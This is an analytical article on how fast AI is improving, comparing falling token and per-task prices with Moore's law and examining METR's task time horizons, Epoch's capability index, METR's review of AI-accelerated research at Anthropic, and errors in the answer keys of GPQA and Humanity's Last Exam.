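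Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made the best-known comparison with Moore's law in February 2025. In *Three Observations*, he claimed that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months. He called this "unbelievably stronger" than Moore's law "at 2x every 18 months", in a passage quoted by the software developer Simon Willison. The 18-month figure is wrong for chip density but matches Moore's 1965 forecast for cost.

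Altman runs a company that sells tokens, so his claim needs checking. His tenfold figure is near the bottom of Epoch AI's range, which makes it cautious for the period he was describing. He also wrote that the price per token dropped about 150-fold between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024, but in Epoch AI's table, GPT-4o cost $7.50 per million tokens at release, only five times less than GPT-4. His figure fits GPT-4o mini, a smaller model released in July 2024 at $0.26 per million tokens. GPT-4o mini beat the original GPT-4 in Chatbot Arena, where people compare two models' answers, so his example holds for that model.

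All these rates apply to a buyer who switches to the cheapest adequate model as soon as one appears. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) grouped models by market tier instead of by performance. Prices halved every 1.10 years among economy models and every 1.55 years among mid-tier models. Both rates are faster than Moore's law, but not by much.

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) gives the most careful estimate for the recent market, and it is also modest. From January 2025 to July 2026, list prices for a constant level of capability fell about 40% a year (95% interval 10% to 59%), a rate that halves the price every 16 months. The estimate comes from a regression that uses benchmark scores to estimate each model's capability. Individual models got only 7% cheaper each year, and the average price of the models on sale rose slightly. Buyers therefore gained almost entirely because new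 models cost about the same as the weaker ones before them.

Even this result is sensitive to the choice of benchmarks. Zhu used ten to link older models with newer ones, and six showed patterns consistent with developers having trained newer models on the questions. Leaving out those six hardly changed the models' ranking, but it changed the distances between them, which a price index depends on. The estimated price decline shrank to 29% a year, almost exactly Moore's pace, and its uncertainty interval included zero.

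This estimate is far below Epoch AI's figures. Zhu covers a later period and the whole market, but neither difference seems to explain the whole gap. When Zhu followed only the cheapest models that met a required level of capability, their price fell by 37% or 57% a year, depending on the level. But among 56 models with usage records for 2025, prices fell about sevenfold a year, and about 22-fold when Zhu gave popular models more weight. The estimated decline can therefore be close to the pace of Moore's law or much faster, depending on which models are included and how they are weighted.

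Token prices have fallen in steps rather than at a steady rate. Half of the decline that Zhu measured came in February and September 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data. Zhu found no fall from January to July 2026. In August 2026, PYMNTS reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all cut or frozen prices within six weeks, so prices may have dropped again.

### Price per completed task

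A customer with a job to finish pays for every token the job takes:

cost of a task = price per token × number of tokens

The number of tokens has mattered more since developers introduced reasoning models, which write long working before they answer. The bill rises whenever the number of tokens grows by a larger factor than the price per token falls, as in this invented example.

| | Older model | Reasoning model |
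|---|---|---|
| Price per million tokens | $10 | $1 |
| Tokens per question | 1,000 | 50,000 |
| Cost per question | 1 cent | 5 cents |

The price per token has fallen by 90%, but each answer costs five times as much. Epoch AI therefore left reasoning models out of its token-price study. For the other models, it found that the full cost of running a benchmark had fallen about as fast as the price per token. The largest gap between the two rates was 200-fold a year compared with 400-fold.

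Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found in *The Price of Progress* that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell five- to tenfold a year in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering. The price of running the newest models on benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because the models were larger and did more reasoning. If those rates held for two years, a customer satisfied with the old score would pay 25 to 100 times less, while one who always wanted the best model would pay 9 to more than 300 times more.

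In September 2026, Epoch AI published a new estimate that the cost of a fixed level of AI performance falls 13-fold each year. For this estimate, Luke Emberson and David Roodman counted every token that a model used. Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, a Portuguese account of their report, gives the example of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model that answered about 81% of GPQA Diamond questions correctly at an average cost of $0.30 per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did equally well for $0.0004 per question.

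A 13-fold yearly fall means the price halves about every three months. Emberson and Roodman compared this with the price of computing, which fell 1.51-fold a year between 1940 and 2001, halving every 20 months. The AI data cover three years, compared with 61 for computing. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* points out that the AI data begin in 2023 and that the earlier part of the curve is an extrapolation.

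The fall also slows down. On average across five benchmarks, the cost of a newly reached level of performance drops 66% a quarter at first and 32% a quarter two years later. That is a change from about 75-fold a year to less than fivefold. Even the slower rate is much faster than Moore's law, but the decline isn't steady, and extrapolating from the first few months would greatly overestimate it. Emberson and Roodman suggest, without testing it, that the first company to reach a level can charge extra until competitors catch up. Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* concludes from this that the cost of producing a given performance may not be falling as fast as its price.

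No independent study has confirmed the 13-fold estimate. Zhu tried to measure the price per task but withdrew the first version's result because the data couldn't show whether the price had risen or fallen. The token counts all came from a single measurement in mid-2026, which Zhu had to apply to earlier months. Zhu's data also cover only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest costs in Emberson and Roodman's study, so they aren't evidence against the estimate either.

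*The Price of Progress* comes closest to identifying the causes. Gundlach and colleagues looked only at open models, which anyone can download and run, to limit the effect of competition on prices. After they divided out the falling price of hardware, a decline of about threefold a year remained, which they attribute to better algorithms. Chips improve about 1.4-fold a year, so algorithms and hardware together explain a fall of roughly 4.2-fold, leaving a factor of 1.2 to 2.4 for competition and other causes. On this rough division, hardware accounts for only 15 to 21% of the decline on a logarithmic scale, so Moore's own mechanism, smaller and cheaper components, accounts for at most that much.

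Even so, AI bills may not fall, because customers tend to give better models harder work. Epoch AI notes that harder tasks often require more steps, and that reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, made new tasks possible largely because models learned to use longer outputs well. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, argues that the rising cost per task reflects this longer work and doesn't mean that AI is becoming expensive relative to people. It estimates that leading models cost roughly 3% as much as a human on the longest tasks they complete half the time, and that this share hasn't risen as those tasks have grown longer.

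## Length of the tasks AI completes, and other capability scores

As AI models improve, people give them longer tasks. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, measures the growth in the length of tasks that AI models can complete. Its chart is the best-known picture of AI progress, and The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* compares the chart's role in the AI boom to that of Moore's curve in the rise of the microchip.

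The chart shows each model's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Length is measured by how long a task takes a skilled person. A model with a one-hour horizon succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person an hour, though the model itself may need more or less time.

### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the five-step method, using 170 tasks and 13 models. Most of the tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

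1. METR recruits skilled people to do each task and times them. They know the field but not the particular project. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so if one engineer needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long.
2. Each model attempts the same tasks, usually several times. A program scores people and models alike.
3. METR fits a curve to each model's results, showing how its chance of success falls as tasks get longer.
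4. The length at which the curve crosses 50% is the model's time horizon.
5. METR plots the horizons of leading models against their release dates on a logarithmic scale.

These are some of the original tasks.

| Human time | Task |
|---|---|
| 3 seconds | Pick out which of four files is a shell script |
| 1 minute | Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia |
| 9 minutes | Find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation |
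| 56 minutes | Write a program that converts data to a new format, working out the rules from examples |
| 8 hours | Rewrite parts of a program that tests trading strategies, aiming to make it 30 times faster |

METR's curve has the formula

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *α* − *β* × log₂(*t*)

where *t* is the human time in minutes and *p* is the model's chance of success. A more capable model has a higher *α*, and *β* describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The left side is zero when *p* is 50%, so the time horizon is 2^(*α*/*β*) minutes.

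Suppose a model has an *α* of 3.6 and a *β* of 0.6. Its horizon is 2⁶, or 64 minutes, and the rest of its curve looks like this.

| Human time | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 92% |
| 16 minutes | 77% |
| 64 minutes | 50% |
| About 4 hours | 23% |
| About 17 hours | 8% |

The same curve crosses 80% at about 13 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found a similar ratio in real models, whose 80% horizons were about one-fifth as long as their 50% horizons. Buyers who need reliable work can therefore expect it only on tasks much shorter than the 50% horizon.

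Under the formula, this model's horizon doubles each time *α* rises by 0.6, so a steady rise in *α* appears on the chart as exponential growth in minutes.

### How the doubling time has changed

In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues reported that the horizon of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and that growth might have sped up in 2024. METR then enlarged the test to 228 tasks, and its January 2026 update (METR, 2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's next large update, came out on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that this update put the doubling time at 3.6 months.

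| Update | Doubling time | Growth in one year |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 (models since 2019) | About 7 months | 3.3 times |
| January 2026 (models since 2024) | 89 days | 17 times |
| November 2026 | 3.6 months | 10 times |

Growth is clearly faster than METR first estimated, but the updates don't show that it keeps accelerating. The November estimate is slightly slower than January's, which had task length doubling every 89 days (2.9 months). The difference may come from the choice of tasks, because METR describes the trend as somewhat sensitive to which ones it includes.

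Individual models show the change of pace too. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023), 40 minutes for o1 (December 2024) and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). The horizon doubled every 6.3 months between GPT-4 and o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, and every 3.4 months between o1 and Claude Opus 4.6.

This difference greatly affects forecasts. Kwa and colleagues extended their trend and projected that models would complete tasks of one working month, or 167 hours, between late 2028 and early 2031. Faisal reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can already finish tasks that take a person about a work week. A working month is a little over two doublings longer, so at 3.6 months per doubling, models would reach it by the middle of 2027.

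METR needed the new tasks because the old ones had become too easy for leading models. Estimating the task length at which a model's success rate falls to 50% requires plenty of tasks that the model fails. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest old tasks, so its 12-hour estimate had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the November update added tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer. It also added more open-ended tasks, including some that require judgment, on which models did worse than on coding.

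It is harder to measure how long people take on longer tasks. In January, METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest. Paying several engineers to spend weeks on each task would be slow and expensive. The top of the chart therefore depends partly on estimates of how long people would take.

### Whether human time measures difficulty

Nobody can count capability the way they can count the transistors on a chip, and some critics consider this a fatal difference between METR's chart and Moore's law. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, the AI critic Marcus praises the care that went into the tasks but thinks that measuring their difficulty by the time people take rests on a flawed premise. For example, a tedious task can take a person all day and still be easy for a machine.

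In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) tested how well the time a task takes humans predicts its difficulty for AI. They used METR's public results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models. METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian replaced this straight line with a flexible curve, fitted to the data and shared by all the models.

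The time humans take on a task predicted its difficulty for AI models fairly well, with one large exception. The curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so half-hour tasks were hardly more difficult for AI models than two-minute ones. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The flexible curve was also better at predicting results that Nguyen and Fithian had held back from the fit.

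This weakens the comparison with Moore's law, because a doubling of the time horizon doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. But it doesn't show that progress has been slower than METR reports. GPT-4's horizon of 4 minutes and o1's of 40 minutes are near the two ends of the flat stretch, so most of the growth from 2023 to 2024 probably required relatively little progress. If so, the acceleration since then may be larger than the chart suggests.

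Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential trend itself. METR's fit doesn't use release dates, so the method doesn't force the horizons to grow exponentially over time.

The time horizons are less certain than their trend. People take very different amounts of time on the same task, and the times for 29% of the 228 tasks are experts' estimates, not measurements. But for forecasting, an error that scales every horizon by the same factor matters less than an error in the doubling time. If every horizon were ten times too long, models would reach any given length 3.3 doublings later than the chart implies, or about a year later at 3.6 months per doubling.

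The curve also can't show why models fail at long tasks. A model might have a small chance of making a fatal mistake in every minute of work, or long tasks might be more likely to contain a step that it can't do at all. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) argues that time-horizon curves can't identify the risk of failure within a task, but repeated runs can. The difference matters to users because rerunning a failed task is worthwhile if the model succeeds on half its attempts at every task, but not if it always succeeds at half the tasks and always fails at the others.

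### Scores that combine many tests

Software is only part of what people want from AI. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) covers more ground by combining many benchmarks into a single score for each model. Like METR's method, it draws on item-response theory, a set of techniques for estimating the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of questions from the same results. The basic assumption is that

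chance of a correct answer = *σ*(*a* × (*θ* − *b*))

where *θ* is the model's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty and *a* describes how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The function *σ* turns any number into a probability and gives 50% when ability equals difficulty. Because models take overlapping sets of tests, the statistician can place them on one scale even if some never took the same test.

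The ECI scale, like the Celsius scale, has no natural zero. One gap between scores can be twice as large as another, but one model's score can't show that it is twice as capable as another model. Doubling is therefore not meaningful for the ECI, and its growth is usually described in points per year.

Epoch AI puts that growth at 14 points a year since late 2024. A Russian article, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), reports that OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the technology writer Naam, cites a rule of thumb that about five ECI points correspond to one doubling of METR's 80% time horizon. By this rule, 14 points a year means a doubling every 4.3 months and 16.4 points a doubling every 3.7 months, both close to METR's latest trend.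 This is some evidence that METR's choice of tasks didn't create the trend, though the two measures aren't independent, since the rule was fitted to METR's data.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested more formally whether progress had sped up. It fitted eight types of curve to the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, and two indexes built from tests in mathematics and machine learning. Each curve was fitted to the scores of earlier AI models, then tested on how well it predicted the scores of later ones, mainly over the following six months.

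On three of the four measures, progress had accelerated. Two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, described it best. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, so Epoch AI couldn't determine an exact growth rate.

The exception was an index based on WeirdML, in which models try to solve unusual machine-learning problems. They get five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. Progress on this index followed a single straight line. The data include only about one year of models released before reasoning models, so the analysis could have missed a real acceleration. Epoch AI also suggests that developers haven't trained their models for such restricted conditions. The three measures that did accelerate concentrate on programming and mathematics, where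 a computer can check answers automatically and developers can use those checks in training. Progress may have accelerated less on work that is harder to check.

### METR's investigation of Anthropic

The strongest claim of recent acceleration concerns one company, Anthropic, which develops Claude. From August to October 2026, four METR researchers spent 11 weeks examining its internal data. They published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November 2026.

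Their clearest evidence is Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR thinks Anthropic is improving its models around twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks, but that the true factor could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3.

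METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, but stresses that this number is very uncertain. Researchers mostly use the models as assistants. In informal polls, they estimated that the newest model let them work up to 12 times faster, which METR treats as very weak evidence. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the reason for the acceleration.

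Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the investigation, thinks a large speedup of individual researchers is plausible. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, points out that better algorithms are only one source of progress. If algorithms and computing power each used to contribute half, and the contribution from computing power stays the same, the contribution from algorithms has to triple for total progress to double.

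Researchers also need computing power for experiments. In Cotra's simple model, where labour and experiments matter equally, progress in algorithms grows only with the square root of labour, so tripling progress takes nine times as much labour. New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Cotra estimates a speedup of perhaps ten times, though she considers much higher or lower values plausible. Her calculation treats capability as the product of algorithms and compute, but work by Gundlach and co-authors on training efficiency calls that formula into question.

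Several caveats apply to the twofold estimate. METR acknowledges that the index measures tasks that are easy to check, and that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster by comparison. Naam adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its competitors. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration.

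The result also depends heavily on unreleased models, which outsiders can't test. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz finds the report convincing, but he concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone would also fit a single jump with no lasting change of pace.

They also cannot examine most of the other evidence. Anthropic had the right to redact confidential information, and METR reports that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the information could help other developers move faster. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who thinks the report "is missing too much". It also quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who agrees that AI is speeding up the company's research but finds it "hard to say exactly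 how much".

The report is good evidence that Anthropic's scores have risen faster. For outsiders, it is much weaker evidence that AI caused most of the increase, because they have to trust METR's reading of data that METR can't publish.

### Test tasks and real work

METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs because each comes with complete instructions and a program can score the result. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that we can therefore learn almost nothing from the chart about whether AI will replace large numbers of workers. He cites METR's own list of how its tasks differ from real work. For example, no task involves other autonomous agents, and few require careful use of a limited resource. Lee points out that in real workplaces goals often change during a job, and people may disagree afterwards about whether someone did it well.

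Kwa and colleagues tried to measure how much this matters. They rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the surroundings change while the model works. Among tasks of the same length, models did worse on the messier ones, but they improved at a similar rate on the messier and tidier halves, with no sign of a plateau on either. But a program had to score even the messiest tasks, so the test excluded much of the work the critics have in mind.

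Better evidence comes from AI companies' own work. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimated how often the company's agents complete real research tasks without help.

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI's agents thus still failed at slightly more than half of the tasks that take two to four hours. METR's trend implies that recent models succeed about half the time at tasks that take a work week, which are 10 to 20 times as long.

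The gap looks even wider at higher reliability. Naam calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, a figure he raised to allow for unclear instructions and faulty tools. Estimates that use ECI scores to extend METR's trend are 41 times longer than Google's figure and 33 times longer than OpenAI's.

Part of this gap probably arises because METR recruits people who are new to a project, while an OpenAI researcher knows the company's code well. Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors working on METR's own software took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. If the same ratio applied at OpenAI, it would reduce Naam's 33-fold gap to between 2- and 7-fold. Naam estimates this effect at up to tenfold and attributes the rest of the gap to the messiness of real work.

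For a forecaster, whether the gap is growing matters more than its size. A constant 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so performance on real work would trail the test results by a year and a half. Naam argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than it would have on METR's trend.

OpenAI's published success rates are more favourable at lower reliability. Its agents completed 35% of the four-to-eight-hour tasks in October, compared with 23% of the two-to-four-hour tasks in March. The length of tasks they complete about a quarter of the time therefore more than doubled in seven months. If success keeps falling with length beyond eight hours as it did between the two length groups, the increase was almost fivefold, or a doubling about every three months.

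Both findings can be true because agents may be getting much better at long tasks while still failing at many short ones for reasons mostly unrelated to length, such as missing context. The results for different kinds of work support this explanation. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models. Doubling the length of a task reduced October's success rate by just 11 percentage points. This comparison is rough because different kinds of tasks may also differ in length, but it suggests that the kind of work matters at least as much as how long it takes.

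According to the Russian article, OpenAI acknowledges that researchers may have started giving agents different tasks as the agents improved. These data understate the improvement if the new tasks were harder, and overstate it if researchers learned which tasks suit an agent. Outside a test, someone also has to decide whether the agent succeeded, and TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* says that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

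### Whether the growth will level off

On METR's chart, growth looks exponential with a bend upwards around 2024. But it may be the early part of an S-curve, which later flattens towards a ceiling. In the simplest version,

growth rate = initial growth rate × (1 − share of the ceiling reached)

This makes an approaching slowdown hard to see. The table shows what would happen to a quantity that initially doubles every 3.6 months.

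| Share of the ceiling reached | Doubling time at that moment | Time until growth has halved |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.6 months | 24 months |
| 10% | 4.0 months | 11 months |
| 25% | 4.8 months | 6 months |
| 50% | 7.2 months | Already halved |

METR's estimates are far too noisy to distinguish a doubling time of 3.6 months from one of 4.0. The trend could therefore slow to half its speed in less than a year without any sign of it in the data yet. Epoch AI's comparison of eight curves doesn't settle whether such a slowdown is near either, because none of the eight is S-shaped.

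An argument that growth will slow has to rest on the causes of that growth. Much of the acceleration since 2024 coincided with a rapid increase in reinforcement learning, which developers could expand quickly because it started as a small share of their computing budgets. Once it takes up a large share, it can grow only as fast as the budgets do.

The case against a slowdown is that AI now helps to produce its successors. METR saw no evidence at Anthropic of a bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months. It wasn't confident, because it had changed its mind about several possible bottlenecks during the investigation. Cotra points out that if the speedup from AI compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. An exponential forecast would then be too low.

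Time horizons also have no obvious ceiling. The method assumes that success keeps falling as tasks get longer. If a model could succeed more than half the time at tasks of any length, its 50% horizon would be infinite, even if it still failed 40% of the time. The chart could therefore rise sharply shortly before the measure stopped being useful.

### Pace and causes compared with Moore's law

Time horizons have so far grown much faster than Moore's law. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, they grow about 100-fold in two years, while the number of components on a chip doubles. They have also grown somewhat faster than training compute, which has doubled every 5.2 months since 2020.

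Much of the difference seems to come from reasoning models. *Think Fast* (2026) estimated that time horizons double about once a year (246 to 387 days, depending on the subject) for models that have to answer immediately. That is still roughly twice Moore's pace, but far slower than METR's trend. The tests differ from METR's, so the comparison gives only a rough idea of how much written reasoning contributes.

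OpenAI has published evidence that supports the same conclusion. The company proposes that developers compare models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text after pretraining. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is as uncertain about the next token as if there were eight equally likely options. Perplexity is closer to a natural unit of capability because measuring it doesn't require timing people on tasks or choosing exam questions.

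Zvi Mowshowitz observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's perplexity data show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. Over the same period, METR's estimate of the time horizon rose from 4 minutes to about 6 hours. Mowshowitz concludes that OpenAI's progress in those years came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. Pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3. The small difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 may be partly an artefact, because scores can also change when developers divide text into tokens differently, and OpenAI tested its models on only a small amount of text.

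Moore's law contributed indirectly, because better chips made it cheaper to train models and to let them reason at length. But better chips alone can't explain a roughly 90-fold increase in time horizon with so little change in perplexity. Developers found a new way to use computing power, and they could expand that use much faster than chips were improving.

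## Exam questions where the AI may be right and the answer key wrong

When a model's answer doesn't match a test's answer key, the grader marks the model wrong, even if the mistake is in the key. This hardly mattered while models failed most hard questions. Now that they answer many of them correctly, errors in the key account for a larger share of the remaining mismatches.

Even fairly simple exams can contain wrong answer keys. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of statistical reasoning in language models, took the multiple-choice questions from three statistics exams and rechecked those where at most one model's answer matched the key. It found two wrong keys among the 25 multiple-choice questions on a high-school exam and none on the other two. One of the wrong keys had swapped simple random sampling and stratified sampling. This method takes little work, but it only finds wrong keys when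 nearly every model's answer differs from the key.

### Why better models make wrong keys more visible

Suppose that a share *e* of a test's keys are wrong and that a model errs on a share *m* of the other questions. Suppose also that the model never gives the same wrong answer as a faulty key. Every faulty key then produces a mismatch, and

share of mismatches where the key is wrong = *e* / (*e* + (1 − *e*) × *m*)

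Take a test of 2,000 questions, of which 100 (5%) have a wrong key.

| Model's error rate on sound questions | Genuine errors | All mismatches | Key is wrong | Key is wrong and model is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1,140 | 1,240 | 8% | 3% |
| 20% | 380 | 480 | 21% | 17% |
| 5% | 95 | 195 | 51% | 49% |

The test has 100 wrong keys in every row, but a better model makes fewer genuine errors, so the wrong keys account for a larger share of the answers marked wrong. The last column is lower than the one before it because a model can also be wrong on a question whose key is wrong. Its figures hold if the model errs on these questions as often as on the others.

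The formula's denominator is the share of questions on which the model and the key differ, which is 100% minus the model's score. Someone who knows the score and roughly what share of the keys are wrong can therefore divide the share of wrong keys by the share of mismatches. If a model scores 90% on a test where 5% of the keys are wrong, the key is wrong in half of the mismatches. A perfect model would score 95% on that test, and all of its recorded errors would be errors in the key.

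### Two ways of selecting hard questions

The designers of GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam both wanted difficult questions with reliable answers, but they selected them in nearly opposite ways.

*GPQA* (Rein, Hou and colleagues, 2024) introduced a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. An expert wrote each question, a second expert in the field answered it and commented, the writer revised it, and a third expert answered the new version. Skilled people from other fields also tried the questions with full web access, spending more than half an hour on each on average. The experts matched the answer key 65% of the time, or 74% excluding clear mistakes that they recognized afterwards. The non-experts matched it 34% of the time.

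The best-known part of the test, GPQA Diamond, keeps 198 questions on which both answering experts matched the key and most of the non-experts didn't. Requiring two experts to confirm the key is an effective way to remove questions with wrong keys. Suppose 5% of keys are wrong, and an expert working alone confirms 70% of correct keys but only 10% of wrong ones. If the experts' errors are independent, both will confirm 49% of the correct keys and 1% of the wrong ones, so only about one in a thousand of the remaining questions has a wrong key. The real figure is probably higher, because experts who learned the same mistake will both confirm a key that repeats it.

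Scores on GPQA Diamond rose from GPT-4's 33% to the more than 90% that Google and OpenAI were reporting for their best models by the end of 2025. A model at that level gives fewer than 20 answers that differ from the key, so ten errors in the key would account for more than half of those mismatches. Differences of a few points between leading models therefore mean little until someone has checked the disputed questions.

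Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) has 2,500 questions from nearly 1,000 contributors, covering over a hundred subjects. Contributors first had to test each question on several leading models (Phan, Gatti et al., 2025, *Humanity's Last Exam*). A question went forward only if the models failed it or, for multiple-choice questions, if they did worse on average than random guessing. The organizers logged over 70,000 attempts, of which about 13,000 met this standard and went to human reviewers. Scale AI, which organized the exam with the Center for AI Safety, reports that 3,000 questions were in the first public release.

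This filter keeps only questions where the models' answers don't match the key. If a contributor's key is wrong, the models will usually "fail" the question. The formula therefore also gives the share of wrong keys among the questions that pass, if *e* is the share of wrong keys among the submissions. About 19% of attempts got through, so if 5% of the submissions had wrong keys that no model matched, wrong keys would make up about 27% of what the reviewers received. This is only an illustration, because nobody knows how many submissions had wrong keys, and contributors may have submitted several versions of the same question.

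The filter also gets worse as models improve. If 5% of submitted questions have wrong keys and the models fail 60% of the sound ones, 8% of the questions that pass will have a wrong key. That share rises to 51% if the models fail only 5% of the sound ones. Anyone who builds a harder exam this way with newer models needs much more careful human review to get keys of the same quality.

Each HLE question received one to three reviews from people with graduate degrees in the field, and then organizers and trained reviewers gave final approval in a second round. But The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that experts spent only a few minutes on each question and didn't have to check its accuracy in full. Contributors also had good reasons to submit questions the models would fail. The 50 best questions earned $5,000 each, the next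 500 earned $500 each, and anyone with an accepted question could become a co-author of the paper.

### Audits of Humanity's Last Exam

In July 2025, FutureHouse, an organization that builds AI systems for scientific research, used human reviewers and AI analysis to check the exam's chemistry and biology questions. It concluded that about 29% of the answers were incorrect or misleading according to published literature, The Decoder reports. FutureHouse then released HLE Bio/Chem Gold, a smaller set of questions that had passed its checks.

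An answer that conflicts with a published paper isn't necessarily wrong, since papers contain errors and contradict one another. The exam's organizers instead estimated how often experts disagreed with the keys. The rate was 15.4% for the public questions as a whole and, after a further review prompted by FutureHouse's criticism, about 18% for biology, chemistry and health. They considered this normal for such difficult material. Some of those disagreements will come from reviewers' mistakes, so 18% isn't an estimate of wrong keys either. Still, neither side's figure is small for an exam on which the first models scored below 10%.

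In February 2026, Zhai, Wang and colleagues published a much larger revision for the Chinese company Alibaba, covering all 2,500 questions (*HLE-Verified*, 2026). Outside experts judged the problem, the answer and the written solution separately, and several models attempted each question eight times. A second group of experts made the final decision. Two teams then proposed repairs for each question that seemed fixable.

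| Result | Questions |
|---|---|
| Correct as released | 668 |
| Revised and then accepted | 1,143 |
| Still uncertain | 689 |

Many of the revised questions had a flaw only in the written solution, which doesn't affect a model's score, so these numbers don't mean that only 27% of the original answers were right. The other flaws included plainly wrong answers and typos that changed a problem's meaning. In one medical question, for example, the answer key gave the wrong part of the brain stem as the site of damage that causes complete paralysis of the nerve controlling most eye movements.

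One can estimate how many questions had a flaw that affected scoring from the models' results before and after the revision.

| Model | Original exam | Revised exam | Corrected questions, before | Corrected questions, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40% | 48% | 19% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39% | 47% | 20% | 50% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33% | 43% | 14% | 52% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25% | 36% | 8% | 47% |
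| Grok 4.1 | 20% | 29% | 8% | 43% |

The last two columns cover only text questions whose problem or answer changed. GPT-5.2 gained 38 points on them and 10 points on the whole exam. If its results on the other questions stayed the same, the corrected questions make up about 26% of the total. The other models' results imply between 24% and 29%.

We can use this estimate to test the formula on models of different strength. For Grok 4.1, the weakest in the table, about 30% of the mismatches on the original exam were on questions that Zhai and colleagues later corrected. For Gemini 3 Pro, the strongest, the share was about 35%. Flawed questions make up a larger share of the better model's apparent errors, as the formula predicts. The increase is modest because even Gemini 3 Pro failed about half of the sound questions.

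The revision may have favoured the models. Zhai and colleagues used answers from leading models to find suspicious questions and sometimes to suggest repairs. If those answers swayed the experts, scores would rise even where the old key was right. Experts made every final decision and were instructed not to treat agreement among models as proof, but only a review by people who hadn't seen the models' answers could rule out that influence. Alibaba also develops the Qwen models and included two of them in the test. The one with published results gained about 8 points, within the range of its competitors' gains.

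The corrections did not change the ranking of the seven models with published results, although Gemini 3 Pro's lead over DeepSeek-V3.2 shrank from 16 points to 12. Wrong answer keys lower every model's score, so they undermine claims about how far AI is from expert level more than claims about which model is best.

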